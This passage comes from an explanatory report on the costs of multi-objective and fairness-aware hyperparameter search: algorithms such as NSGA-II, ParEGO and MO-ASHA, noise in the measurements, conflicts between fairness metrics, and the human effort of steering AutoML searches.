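A single run is poor evidence of how well a method usually works. Qu and Lu ran their full system, in which a second loop rewrites the search procedure, three times from the same starting program. It improved the score by 0.065, 0.011 and 0.058, so one run alone could have suggested a large gain or a small one. Another version made large gains in two of its three runs, although the new search code it wrote had not been successfully applied in either. Without the detailed records, those gains would have been credited to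 the new code.

People are also more likely to publish a striking run than a dull one, so collected reports overrepresent both successes and spectacular failures. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, stress the importance of independently evaluating such demonstrations.

A more basic limitation is that the reports don't measure what the search may have neglected. Karpathy's log records the score, the memory used and a short description of each change. It doesn't record how well the models write, so readers can't tell from it whether the models got better or worse in other ways.

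### The advantage of scorable problems

Karpathy wrote that agents could work on any metric "that is reasonably efficient to evaluate", and invited people to consider whether their own problem qualified. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) discuss problems that don't qualify. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first test of whether frontier agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

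Those rejections are direct evidence that agents are weak at open-ended work, but one round of reviews cannot show that the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. Chen and colleagues' agents arrived at ideas close to current human research, such as the reused block, but they had a score to guide them.

If the gap is real, it gives developers a reason to put more automated effort into whatever they can score. Suppose the bank wants its loan model to be accurate and also wants refused applicants to understand the reasons they are given. An agent can test 100 changes for accuracy overnight. Testing the explanations means showing them to people, and the team might manage a few versions a week. Even if the team cared equally about both, accuracy would probably improve much faster.

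This would be a pull towards measurable aims in general rather than towards a single aim. An agent can work on speed, memory and the gap between men and women as readily as on accuracy, because software can calculate them all. Scores may also become easier to produce as agents get better at writing tests. A team could use the time that agents save on improving accuracy to talk to more applicants.

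The evidence doesn't yet show which of these effects is stronger. Kapoor and colleagues compare how well AI performs on two kinds of task. A study of whether developers neglect one kind would also need data on how they divide computing budgets and staff time between the two, before and after they start using agents.

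## What multi-objective search costs

In the fraud experiment, the fairness-aware search needed no more training than the ordinary one, but it still ranked models by a single score and returned a single model. A team that wants several models to choose from has to train more candidates, has a weaker ranking to guide the search, and may need slower algorithms. It also has to measure every objective, with some noise in each measurement, and someone has to choose the final model.

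### Covering the front

Egele and colleagues point out that when objectives conflict and can vary continuously, the Pareto front has one dimension fewer than the number of objectives. With two objectives the front is a curve, and a team that wants to see ten steps along each trade-off needs ten models. With three objectives the front is a surface, so the team needs 10 × 10 = 100 models, and with four it needs 1,000.

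A multi-objective search has to train more models than it takes to cover the Pareto front, because many of the models it tries will not be on the front. In population-based training, for instance, a larger population helped more with three aims than with two. But few teams need to cover the whole front. A bank that would never accept an accuracy below 75 per cent can ignore the part of the front below that. When two aims rise and fall together, the front is also narrow in that direction, so fewer points are enough to cover it.

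Using more processors shortens a search but can increase the total processor time. Egele and colleagues searched for networks that predict how a treatment affects the growth of cancer cells, with prediction error, running time and size as the three objectives. In 30 minutes, 640 graphics processors matched the result that 40 reached in two and a half hours, but the larger search used 320 processor-hours instead of 100.

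### How many candidates dominance can separate

The number of undominated candidates grows quickly as aims are added, as in the earlier count for 30 random candidates with independent scores. It grows even faster when the aims conflict.

*Maxima in Hypercubes* (Bai, Devroye and colleagues, 2005) studies this count and also considers scores that trade off. There, the candidates are spread evenly over a region where the scores are all positive and add up to at most 1, so a high score on one aim leaves less room for the others. The table gives the expected number of undominated candidates out of 32 in both cases.

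| Aims | Independent scores | Scores that trade off |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 19 |
| 4 | 15 | 26 |

A method that keeps the best third of its 32 candidates keeps 10 or 11. With two independent objectives, four candidates are undominated, and the method can fill the remaining places from the next front. With four independent objectives, or three that trade off, there are more undominated candidates than places, so the method needs another rule to choose among them.

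A larger pool helps, since only about 76 of 1,000 independent candidates would be undominated on four objectives. But a search that stops trials early or copies models during training has to choose among the candidates it has at that moment.

### What the algorithms spend

NSGA-II, the evolutionary method used in some of the architecture searches, sorts candidates into successive fronts and, within each front, prefers those with the most distant neighbours. This ranking takes very little of the search's computation, nearly all of which goes into training. Egele and colleagues warn that methods like NSGA-II can take several generations to differ much from random sampling. On the cancer task, NSGA-II reached a hypervolume of 0.28 with 40 processors, against 0.34 for their own Bayesian method. With 640 processors, which allowed many more trials, both reached 0.66. They ran each search only once,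 so small differences may be due to chance.

ParEGO, which the face-recognition team used, turns every past result into a single score instead of ranking results by dominance. At each step it draws new random weights and uses them to recompute the scores with a version of the Chebyshev rule. It then fits a statistical model to those scores and chooses the next candidate as ordinary Bayesian optimisation would. Most of the extra time goes into refitting the model and choosing a candidate.

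A search using expected hypervolume improvement looks for the candidate that would, on average, add most to the hypervolume. The bank's models A, B and C dominate an area of 92. A new model with 76 per cent accuracy and a gap of 2 points would add 4. If the software estimated that a candidate had an even chance of matching that model and would otherwise add nothing, the expected improvement would be 2. The software has to make this calculation for many candidates at every step, and the work grows exponentially with the number of aims.

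In *Multi-Objective Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization with Application to Fairness* (2020), Schmucker, Donini and colleagues timed how long search methods take to choose the next candidate. They used four artificial test functions, three with two objectives and one with three, and ran each method for 100 steps. The table gives the average seconds per step, almost all of it spent choosing the candidate.

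| Method | Two aims | Three aims |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Bayesian optimisation of one aim | 2.0–2.8 | 2.4 |
| ParEGO | 19–23 | 25 |
| Expected hypervolume improvement | 328–802 | Stopped after 24 hours |

At 802 seconds a step, 100 steps take more than 22 hours, not counting model training. Software has improved since 2020, and newer versions usually approximate the calculation when there are more than two objectives. The time also matters less when training is slow. If each model took three hours to train, 802 seconds would add only about 7 per cent to that time.

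Slower methods of choosing candidates did not always lead to better models. When Schmucker and colleagues tuned classifiers for accuracy and fairness on the Adult and COMPAS data, ParEGO and several slower methods found Pareto fronts of about the same quality as random search in the same number of trials. This suggested spending less effort on choosing candidates and more on stopping poor ones early.

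### MO-ASHA

MO-ASHA does this by extending a form of successive halving to several objectives. In its usual setting, every candidate starts with one pass through the data, and the best third at each level go on to 3, 9, 27 and then 81 passes. Ordinary successive halving waits for every candidate in a round to finish before promoting any. MO-ASHA instead acts whenever a machine is free, promoting a candidate that is currently in the best third of its level or starting a new random one if there is none to promote.

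The software sorts candidates into fronts to find the best third. Within a front, it uses either NSGA-II's spacing rule or EpsNet, which repeatedly picks the candidate farthest from those already chosen. Multi-objective PBT picks candidates the same way. A team can therefore keep early stopping with several objectives, which Optuna's pruners do not support.

Schmucker, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-objective Asynchronous Successive Halving*, tested it on three tasks.

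| Task | Aims | Runs per method | Machines and time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 15,625 image networks, on three datasets | Error and prediction time | 10 | Four workers; 3, 5 or 8 hours |
| Predicting income on Adult | Error and one to three measures of unfairness | 10 | Four workers; 30 minutes |
| Training small language models | Perplexity, word error and prediction time | 5 | One worker; 12 hours |

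Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts real text, and word error measures how often its top prediction for the next word is wrong. The language-model task alone took 720 hours of GPU time. The experiments on each task compared random search with five versions of MO-ASHA. Two versions sorted candidates into fronts, and three combined each candidate's scores using 100 random sets of weights.

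The two sorting versions generally gave the largest hypervolumes. On the hardest image dataset, the three versions that combined scores concentrated on very fast networks and missed the slower, more accurate ones, and random search did better than two of them. On the easiest image dataset, all versions of MO-ASHA performed about equally. Random search did worst on the language models, where training takes a lot of compute and it spent much of its time on poor candidates.

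On Adult, Schmucker and colleagues also compared the lowest error each method found when the share of positive predictions could differ between men and women by at most 0.1. The five versions of MO-ASHA had average errors of 0.164 to 0.167, and random search had 0.166. A Bayesian search that knew the limit in advance had 0.167, though its results varied more between runs. So for a user with one definite limit, the choice of method made almost no difference to average error on this dataset. The benefit of a front is that a user who later wants a limit of 0.05 can pick another model from it without a new search.

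### Tuning only what matters for each trade-off

Tuning fewer hyperparameters at a time can also save trials. For example, the number of trees in a random forest may greatly affect its speed but barely affect its accuracy, so a search that currently puts most weight on accuracy could keep that number fixed. Theodorakopoulos, Wever and Lindauer (2026) built this idea into ParEGO in *Dynamic Hyperparameter Importance for Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization*.

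1. For the first third of the trials, the search runs as usual and collects results.
2. After that, a statistical model estimates how much each hyperparameter could improve the score under the current weights. The estimate is a Shapley value, which averages the gain from tuning that hyperparameter over every possible combination of the others.
3. The search keeps the smallest group of hyperparameters that accounts for 80 per cent of the estimated gain. It fixes the rest at their values in the best configuration so far.
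4. It keeps the same weights for ten trials, so that it has time to use what it has learned, and then draws new ones. About one trial in ten is a random configuration from the full range, in case the estimates are wrong.

Theodorakopoulos and colleagues report that their method improved the quality of the final front over standard ParEGO by 62 per cent on tuning tasks and 71 per cent on artificial functions. Performance fell when they replaced the estimates with a random choice of hyperparameters, so the estimates seem to carry useful information.

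The estimates added about 9 seconds per trial on the tuning tasks and 58 on the artificial functions. Suppose the new method needs 400 trials to match 500 trials of the old one, and each trial takes c seconds without the estimates. With 58 extra seconds per trial, the new method saves time when 400(c + 58) < 500c, or c > 232. With 9 extra seconds, it saves time when c > 36. Most neural networks take longer than that to train, but a random forest on 1,000 rows does not.

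The tuning tasks had only seven or eight hyperparameters, and Theodorakopoulos and colleagues chose 20 of the tasks because different hyperparameters mattered for different trade-offs. The method also beat ParEGO on 20 randomly chosen tasks. The researchers did not test more than three aims. The same technique also sped up searches with one aim, so it may not narrow the difference in search time between one aim and several.

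The study also shows that an algorithm's performance on artificial problems can be a poor guide to its performance on real ones. Expected hypervolume improvement did very well on the artificial functions but soon stopped making progress on the tuning tasks, where the new method overtook it after 15 to 20 per cent of the trials. The new method does not start narrowing the search until a third of the way through, so its early lead must have come from other features of the software.

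### Measurement and noise

Some aims take almost no computation to measure, but others can take more than training the model. One of these is stability, which is how consistent a model's answers would be if its training data had been slightly different. *VirnyFlow* (Herasymuk, Protsiv and Stoyanovich, 2025) describes a system that can tune for stability alongside accuracy and fairness. To score one candidate, the system trains 50 copies on random samples of the data and compares their answers. If 45 copies would approve an applicant and five would not, the stability for that applicant is (45 − 5)/50 = 0.8. A search over 800 candidates, the limit in one of the paper's experiments, could therefore involve about 40,000 training runs.

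A measure can be easy to compute and still be too noisy to guide a search. If 100 of the bank's 300 validation applicants are women, and a model rates 70 per cent of both sexes as good risks, the standard error of the measured gap is √(0.21/100 + 0.21/200), or about 5.6 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points for accuracy. Even allowing for the part of this error that all the models share, models B and C, whose gaps are 4 points and 1 point, could easily swap ranks on new data. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take more than 9,000 applicants.

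Herasymuk and colleagues found similar noise in practice. On an employment dataset with 15,000 rows, one ordinary AutoML tool produced models whose rate of missed positives differed between groups by 0.012 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.019 between runs. With that much variation, a search that selected a model with a gap of 0.01 over one with a gap of 0.02 would mostly be choosing at random.

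Noise also makes dominance harder to detect as objectives are added. Suppose one model is truly better than another on every objective by one standard error of the measured difference, and the errors are independent. It will score better on any one objective 84 per cent of the time, on both of two objectives 71 per cent of the time, and on all of four objectives only 50 per cent of the time. When it doesn't score better on every objective, the worse model can stay on the Pareto front.

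### The choice at the end

After the search, the team still has to pick a model. People can look at the front on a chart when there are two aims, but with four they may have dozens of models and no simple way to picture them. A team that already knows its trade-off can search on a single score, so computing a front makes sense mainly when people expect to learn something from seeing the alternatives.

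### Three cheaper substitutes

A team that does not need a front has three cheaper options.

| Substitute | What the team must decide first | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A constraint on the second aim | The limit | A law, a device or a contract fixes the limit |
| A fixed weighted score | The rate of exchange between the aims | The aims have known prices, or the team would accept any reasonable balance |
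| A check on the winner | What counts as a pass | Most good models would pass, or the measure is too expensive to use on every candidate |

Constraints such as memory limits fit easily into Bayesian optimisation. The usual method, according to Franceschi and colleagues, multiplies a candidate's expected improvement by its estimated probability of meeting the limit. A candidate with an expected improvement of 0.6 points and a 50 per cent chance of fitting in a phone's memory scores 0.3. One with an expected improvement of 0.4 points and a 90 per cent chance scores 0.36, so the search tries the second. The method works poorly if no early trial meets the limit, because there is then no acceptable model to improve on. The best settings often lie right at the limit, so a search that avoids every violation may miss them.

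A constraint can also make a multi-objective search more efficient. In the cancer experiment, Egele and colleagues penalised any model whose error measure was 0.15 or more, because a standard model had already reached 0.13. With the same computation, the number of models below the limit rose from 177 to 3,454. They caution that such a limit is hard to set without prior knowledge of the problem. A limit that excluded none of the front gave results similar to or worse than having no limit.

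A search with a fixed weighted score takes about as much compute as any single-objective search and allows early stopping, but people often cannot tell what a set of weights will produce. Herasymuk and colleagues tried ten sets on data about public health insurance, aiming for a high F1 and smaller gaps between the sexes and between racial groups in the share of people the model selected. One set reduced F1 by about 0.11. Another reduced it by only about 0.02 but left a racial gap 0.06 wider. A team that has to run a new search for each set of weights may use as much compute as a search for the whole front would have taken.

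Checking only the winning model against the second objective takes the least work, and it is enough when the model already does well on that objective. In the same study, Herasymuk and colleagues gave their multi-objective system and two AutoML tools that optimised only F1 an hour for each search. On the diabetes and employment datasets, the tools' models were nearly as good as the multi-objective system's on the second objective, so they would probably have passed a final check. On the insurance data, a check would have revealed a racial gap of about 0.18 in the tools' models but would not have reduced it. The multi-objective system's gap was 0.07, but its F1 was lower (0.60 against 0.63).

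When a measure takes a lot of compute, a team can apply it to a few finalists instead of only the winner. Measuring stability for the ten best of 800 candidates takes 500 training runs instead of 40,000. This works if the finalists differ enough in stability to give the team a choice.

### Computing costs and the cost of a valid measure

Most of the extra work described above is computation. A team can reduce it with early stopping, better algorithms or a smaller search, and it gets cheaper as hardware prices fall. These savings don't apply to the work of deciding what to measure and checking that the number means what people think it means. Herasymuk and colleagues argue that software cannot settle which fairness measure suits a problem, because the choice depends on the setting and needs people who understand it. Schmucker and colleagues note that fairness definitions can conflict so badly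 that a model satisfying all of them would be no better than one that guesses at random or gives everyone the same answer.

The three substitutes (a constraint, a weighted score and a final check) all need a valid measure of the second aim, just as a full multi-objective search does. If the bank cannot say what it means to treat men and women equally, or has no record of which applicants are women, no choice of algorithm will help. Once it has a sound measure, it can use it in every later search. For a property such as fairness, agreeing on a definition and collecting the data to apply it may therefore take more work than the search itself.

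## What it costs to ask people during the search

It takes people time to choose what a search should measure and how much each aim should count. A team can state its preferences before the search, steer the search while it runs, or choose from the Pareto front afterwards. Users of the BlackRock tool state their preferences first, so they must decide before seeing any models. A team that waits until the end can choose only from the models the search happened to find.

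Steering is a compromise between the two. *Multi-Objective Automatic Machine Learning with AutoxgboostMC* (Pfisterer, Coors and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which the user picks the measures and a budget, starts the search and looks at the first results. The user can then narrow the range of trade-offs to explore, or change the hyperparameter ranges, before the next trials. Pfisterer and colleagues acknowledge that AutoML originally set out to take people out of this loop, but they want to bring people back because it is hard to specify a trade-off without knowing which ones are possible.

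Steering can also make better use of the last few trials. When trials are slow, a search finds only a few undominated models, and the one the user would like best is probably not among them. In *One Step Preference Elicitation in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, Ungredda, Marchi and Montrone (2021) therefore ask the user only once, shortly before the end. The software predicts the whole front from the results so far, the user picks a point on it, and the search tries one last time to find a solution the user prefers. In their tests, this gave significantly better solutions than having the user choose from the front at the end.

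Other methods ask more often. *Multi-Attribute Bayesian Optimization With Interactive Preference Learning* (2019) describes a loop that asks the user to compare two earlier results before every new trial. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2023) combines such comparisons with requests for improvement and tests the method on hyperparameter problems. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) proposes separate rounds of questions between slow experiments.

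### Learning a score from comparisons

Many of these methods ask which of two results a person prefers, because that is easier than writing a formula. In the bank example, let w again be the points of accuracy that one point of the gap is worth. If the team prefers B to A, w must be above 1/8, and if it also prefers B to C, w must be below 1. These two answers narrow the range for w considerably without the team having to name a number.

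In *Interactive Hyperparameter Optimization in Multi-Objective Problems via Preference Learning*, Giovanelli, Tornede and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to whole Pareto fronts. Their learning algorithm trained a neural network and saved copies after different amounts of training. More training usually raised accuracy but used more energy, so each combination of settings, such as learning rate and number of layers, produced its own front. The search therefore had to rank fronts, which normally requires the user to choose a formula such as hypervolume. Few users know which formula matches what they want, so the method learns one from them in four steps.

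1. Sample fronts. The software tries random hyperparameter settings and stores the front that each one produces.
2. Ask about pairs. The user looks at two fronts at a time and says which is better. Eight fronts give 8 × 7/2 = 28 pairs.
3. Learn a ranking function. The software describes each front by a list of numbers f, made up of its models' scores on accuracy and energy. It then looks for a list of weights w such that w·f is higher for the preferred front in each pair, with a penalty for every pair it gets wrong.
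4. Tune against the function. SMAC, the tuner used in the face-recognition study, searches for the settings whose front has the highest value of w·f.

The learned function again gives one number, so the last step is an ordinary single-objective search. The advantage is that the number comes from the user's choices between real fronts instead of a formula picked in advance. But the function can reflect only what the user saw. These fronts showed only accuracy and energy use, so neither the user's choices nor the function learned from them could have reflected whether a network treated women unfairly.

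### How well the learned score worked

No real people took part in the experiment. Giovanelli and colleagues simulated four kinds of user, each of whom answered every comparison according to one formula:

- Hypervolume.
- Spacing, which measures how unevenly the models are spread along the front.
- Maximum spread, which measures how far apart the ends of the front are.
- R2, which measures how close the front comes to an ideal point.

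They then ran 30-evaluation searches on 32 datasets, using the learned score, the formula the user had in mind, or one of the other three formulas.

| What the simulated user wanted | Learned score | Right formula | Wrong formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| High hypervolume | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.52, 0.52, 0.77 |
| Low spacing | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03, 0.04, 0.04 |
| High maximum spread | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.19, 0.19, 0.23 |
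| Low R2 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.22, 0.45, 0.47 |

The learned score did nearly as well as the right formula, and it beat a wrong one in 10 of 12 cases, often by a wide margin. In the two exceptions, the user wanted a high hypervolume and the search used R2, or the reverse. These two formulas evidently favour similar fronts. A user who chose hypervolume would therefore lose much only if they cared about even spacing or a wide spread, and it is unclear how many people want either for its own sake, since a front of poor models can still be perfectly evenly spaced.

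ParEGO, which needs no input from the user, also roughly matched the learned score on hypervolume (0.75) and R2 (0.22), but did much worse on spacing (0.04) and maximum spread (0.20). So the comparisons were worth making only for users with less common preferences, such as for spacing or maximum spread.

Using 140 comparisons instead of 28 made almost no difference to the results. This is encouraging, but a formula made those comparisons, and real users can get tired and contradict themselves. Suppose a user gives the answer they would give on reflection only 80 per cent of the time. Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer would raise this to about 90 per cent if the mistakes were independent, but the user would have to make 84 comparisons instead of 28. Giovanelli and colleagues consider the method practical only for two aims, because people would struggle to compare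 fronts with three or more dimensions.

### When measures of fairness conflict

Fairness usually needs more than two aims, because a search that improves one measure of fairness can neglect another. Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework*, introduce ManyFairHPO, which searches for a high F1 score and low values on four measures of unfairness:

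- Demographic parity compares the groups' acceptance rates.
- Equal opportunity compares acceptance rates among qualified people only.
- Equalised odds averages the differences among qualified and unqualified people.
- Inverse distance checks whether individuals with the same true outcome get the same prediction.

Their law school data show how equal opportunity can conflict with equal acceptance rates. Of every 100 applicants, 92 are white and eight are Black, and 50 of the white applicants and one of the Black applicants count as qualified. A model that accepted exactly the qualified applicants would have no gap in equal opportunity, but it would accept 54 per cent of white applicants and 12.5 per cent of Black applicants. To accept half of each group, it would have to turn down four qualified white applicants and accept three unqualified Black applicants. No choice of hyperparameters can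 remove this conflict, because it comes from the different qualification rates in the data.

Robertson and colleagues quantify such conflicts by what they call contrast. One search optimises F1 and a measure i, and another optimises F1 and a measure j. The contrast is the second search's hypervolume on F1 and j minus the first search's hypervolume on the same two scores. A large value means that optimising for i does little for j. With random forests on the Adult census data, the contrast between inverse distance and equal opportunity was 0.337, where hypervolume runs from 0 to 1.

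The conflicts varied greatly between datasets. On COMPAS, some contrasts were negative. A search for demographic parity found a better front for equal opportunity than a search for equal opportunity itself did. Robertson and colleagues trace this to a single model, so it may have been luck.

Including all four fairness measures in one search did little harm to the trade-off between F1 and each measure. The fronts from 150 runs with five objectives were about as good as those from 600 runs with two. But someone still has to choose a model from a five-dimensional front.

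Robertson and colleagues illustrate this choice with two imaginary stakeholders, a university's diversity committee and the university itself, which wants to maintain its academic standards. They first agree to weight F1 and demographic parity equally. They then compare two models with similar error. The first has a smaller gap between the groups' acceptance rates (18 percentage points rather than 23), but it accepts more unqualified Black applicants. If those students struggled, later decision-makers might take this as evidence against the whole group. The stakeholders therefore change the weights to 0.5 for F1, 0.2 for demographic parity and 0.3 for inverse distance, and the software picks the model with the best weighted sum.

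The final choice again depends on one number, but the stakeholders set the weights after seeing what was possible. The example shows how such a discussion could go, but not how long one would take or whether it would succeed, because Robertson and colleagues wrote both sides of it. Their committee agrees to cut the weight on demographic parity from 0.5 to 0.2, which a real committee might have refused. They acknowledge that the method assumes a compromise is possible.

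### Rules that people can dispute

People can also tell a search what to avoid. *HAMLET4Fairness* (Giovanelli, Pisano and Calegari, 2026) describes a system in which data scientists and experts in the field write rules about how to build a model. A rule can require or forbid a step, or fix the order of two steps. For instance, a rule might require a step that reduces bias to come before any other data preparation.

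The software arranges the rules and the possible designs in a graph that shows which of them conflict. It excludes any design that breaks a rule, but if two rules contradict each other, it applies neither, and people decide what to do. After a round of searching for accuracy and fairness, the software looks for patterns among the good and bad designs and proposes new rules, which people can accept, change or reject.

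Giovanelli, Pisano and Calegari tested this on German Credit, Adult and COMPAS, giving each search 60 minutes. On German Credit, all versions did about equally well. On the other two datasets, combining rules written in advance with rules the software found gave the best results. The prewritten rules helped most in the first ten minutes, when an ordinary search has little information to guide it.

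This is some evidence that prior knowledge saves computation, but the experiment didn't count the human work. The 60 minutes exclude the time spent writing the first rules, and the software accepted its own proposals if they passed a threshold of 0.6. The runs produced around 100 rules. At two minutes each, an expert would need more than three hours to review them all.

Some of the proposals did need a person's judgement. On German Credit, for example, a threshold could not determine whether to follow the rules based on accuracy or those based on fairness. The accuracy rules required preparation steps that the fairness rules discouraged, because designs with those steps but no bias reduction discriminated against divorced or separated men.

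### What a fairness metric leaves out

*Can Fairness be Automated?* (Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a search with many fairness measures deals with only part of the problem. To measure fairness, a team has to know which groups are at risk, and a model may fail a group that nobody thought to check. The team then has to choose a measure, and each measure rests on moral assumptions. For example, whether equal acceptance rates are the right aim depends on why the groups differ and what happens to people who are wrongly accepted.

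A measure can also improve without anyone being better off. Suppose the bank's model wrongly refuses 5 per cent of creditworthy men and 10 per cent of creditworthy women. Raising the men's rate to 10 per cent would close the gap without helping any women. Similarly, an employer could interview equal shares of male and female applicants but choose the least qualified women, who would be unlikely to get the job.

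A better metric would fix the bank example. If the bank minimised the refusal rate of the worst-treated group instead of the gap, it would gain nothing by refusing more men. Many other loopholes probably have a similar fix, but someone first has to notice them, which usually means studying the models and their effects on people. Weerts and colleagues don't want developers to give up on metrics. They think a limited measure is often better than none, and they point out that people who build models by hand face the same difficulties.

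Other choices lie outside the model, so a hyperparameter search can't explore them. Arrest records reflect how the police behave as well as who commits crimes, so a model can predict them fairly and still be unjust. A city can use machine learning to look for benefit fraud, or to find people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied. A court can reduce the harm of wrongly predicting that someone will reoffend by sending that person to a community programme instead of jail.

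Adding a fairness score to the software may even make people less careful. Weerts and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. A team may assume that the software has taken care of fairness because it reports a score. The researchers suggest designing the software to make users stop and think before they accept a result, which gives up some of the speed that people want from automation.

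They conclude that "fairness cannot be automated", but still see a use for automated search because a quick search lets people look at the models, reconsider what they want and search again. For this, they prefer a Pareto front over a fixed limit on unfairness, since the front shows how much predictive performance would be lost at each limit.

Weerts and colleagues also do not endorse using existing benchmarks to claim progress in fairness, since a good result on COMPAS has no clear connection to what happens in courts. The ManyFairHPO and HAMLET4Fairness studies both rely on such datasets, so their results show that a search can balance several formulas, but not that it makes real decisions fairer.

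### Human-centred AutoML and the case for full automation

In *Position*, a paper that calls for "human-centered" AutoML, Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024) extend the argument beyond fairness. They complain that many tools are built to be started once and left to run, although people often discover what they want only by discussing early results with experts in the field. They want tools that explain their choices, let users change the aims and the search space, and draw on what experts already know. For example, a bank may have to explain its credit decisions, but a tool that hasn't been given this requirement could choose a very complex model that is only slightly better than a simple one.

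The main argument for full automation is efficiency. AutoML was meant to let people without expertise build models and to free experts for other work, and every question to an expert uses some of the time it was meant to free. Questions can also hold up a search while people sleep. An agent like Karpathy's can run about 100 experiments overnight, but if it stopped for approval after the tenth and nobody saw the request until morning, it would run only ten.

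Lindauer and colleagues argue that combining people and software need not take more resources overall, because human knowledge saves trials, though they agree that experts' time is precious and that a tool should use as little of it as possible. Their argument is most convincing for very large models. A team that has the budget for only one or two training runs cannot search much, so it has to rely on experience, and nobody would leave a month-long run on thousands of processors unattended. For smaller models, the saving is less certain. Lindauer and colleagues also do not test their argument by comparing the hours experts spend with the computation they save.

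In 2024, Lindauer and colleagues thought it unlikely that AutoML would soon make major research breakthroughs without experts closely involved. That view has dated, because agents can now rewrite training code and find new designs by themselves. This weakens the case for asking people for technical advice, but not for asking them what they want, since an agent that is better at finding models still needs information about which models people would prefer. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), which concerns AutoML in human resources, predicts that people will move from operating such systems to supervising and auditing them.

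### Which human costs researchers have measured

The studies described here measure computation and model quality much more carefully than they measure human work.

| Cost | Evidence in these studies |
|---|---|
| Number of questions | Measured with simulated users: 28 comparisons were enough for two aims |
| Experts' hours | Not measured |
| Mental effort | Surveyed among real people, but for choosing pictures |
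| Delay while the search waits | Not measured |
| Inconsistent answers | Included in some statistical models, but not measured in tuning |
| Disagreement between people | Illustrated with imaginary stakeholders |
| Difficulty of repeating the result | Not measured |

In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), participants used four feedback methods to choose computer-generated magazine covers that balanced realism against vivid colour. They then rated each method for mental effort, how well it let them express themselves, and how much they trusted it. The same approach would work for model tuning, but people can judge a picture at a glance, while a loan model takes much longer to understand.

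Such studies are lacking partly because they are expensive. Liao and Steimle (2025), who work on interface design, call collecting data from users "costly and often impractical" in *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models*. They train their software on simulated users before using it with real ones, which reduces the number of questions provided that real users resemble the simulated ones.

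The delay depends on when the method asks its questions. A user can answer all 28 comparisons in one sitting before the main search begins, and a single question near the end causes only one interruption. A method that asks before every trial needs someone available throughout the search, or the machines sit idle.

Inconsistent answers are hard to deal with because the software can't distinguish a mistake from a change of mind without another question. Suppose the bank's team prefers C to B on Monday and A to C on Friday. The first answer requires a weight above 1, and the second a weight below 4/11, so no weight fits both. The software can treat one answer as a mistake, as methods that allow for randomness do. But the team may have changed its mind after learning more about the models, and letting people do so is one of the main reasons for asking them during the search.

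When several people have a say, the result also depends on how the team combines their views. Suppose one member thinks a point of gap is worth 0.1 points of accuracy, and another thinks it is worth 2. The first ranks the models A, B, C, and the second ranks them C, B, A. Averaging the two weights gives 1.05, which selects C. The geometric mean is about 0.45, which selects B, and B looks like the natural compromise. With a plain average, a member can also gain influence by stating a more extreme weight. Under either rule, the loan applicants have no say, though they have the most to lose from an unfair model.

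A search that involves people is also harder to repeat. Another team can rerun an ordinary search if it has the code, the data, the score and the random seeds. To rerun an interactive search, the team also needs every answer the user gave and when in the search they gave it. A written record solves this problem, and the rules in HAMLET4Fairness are a readable example. But a record only lets others replay one person's choices. To find out how much the result depends on that person, researchers would have to give the same search to several people and compare the resulting models.
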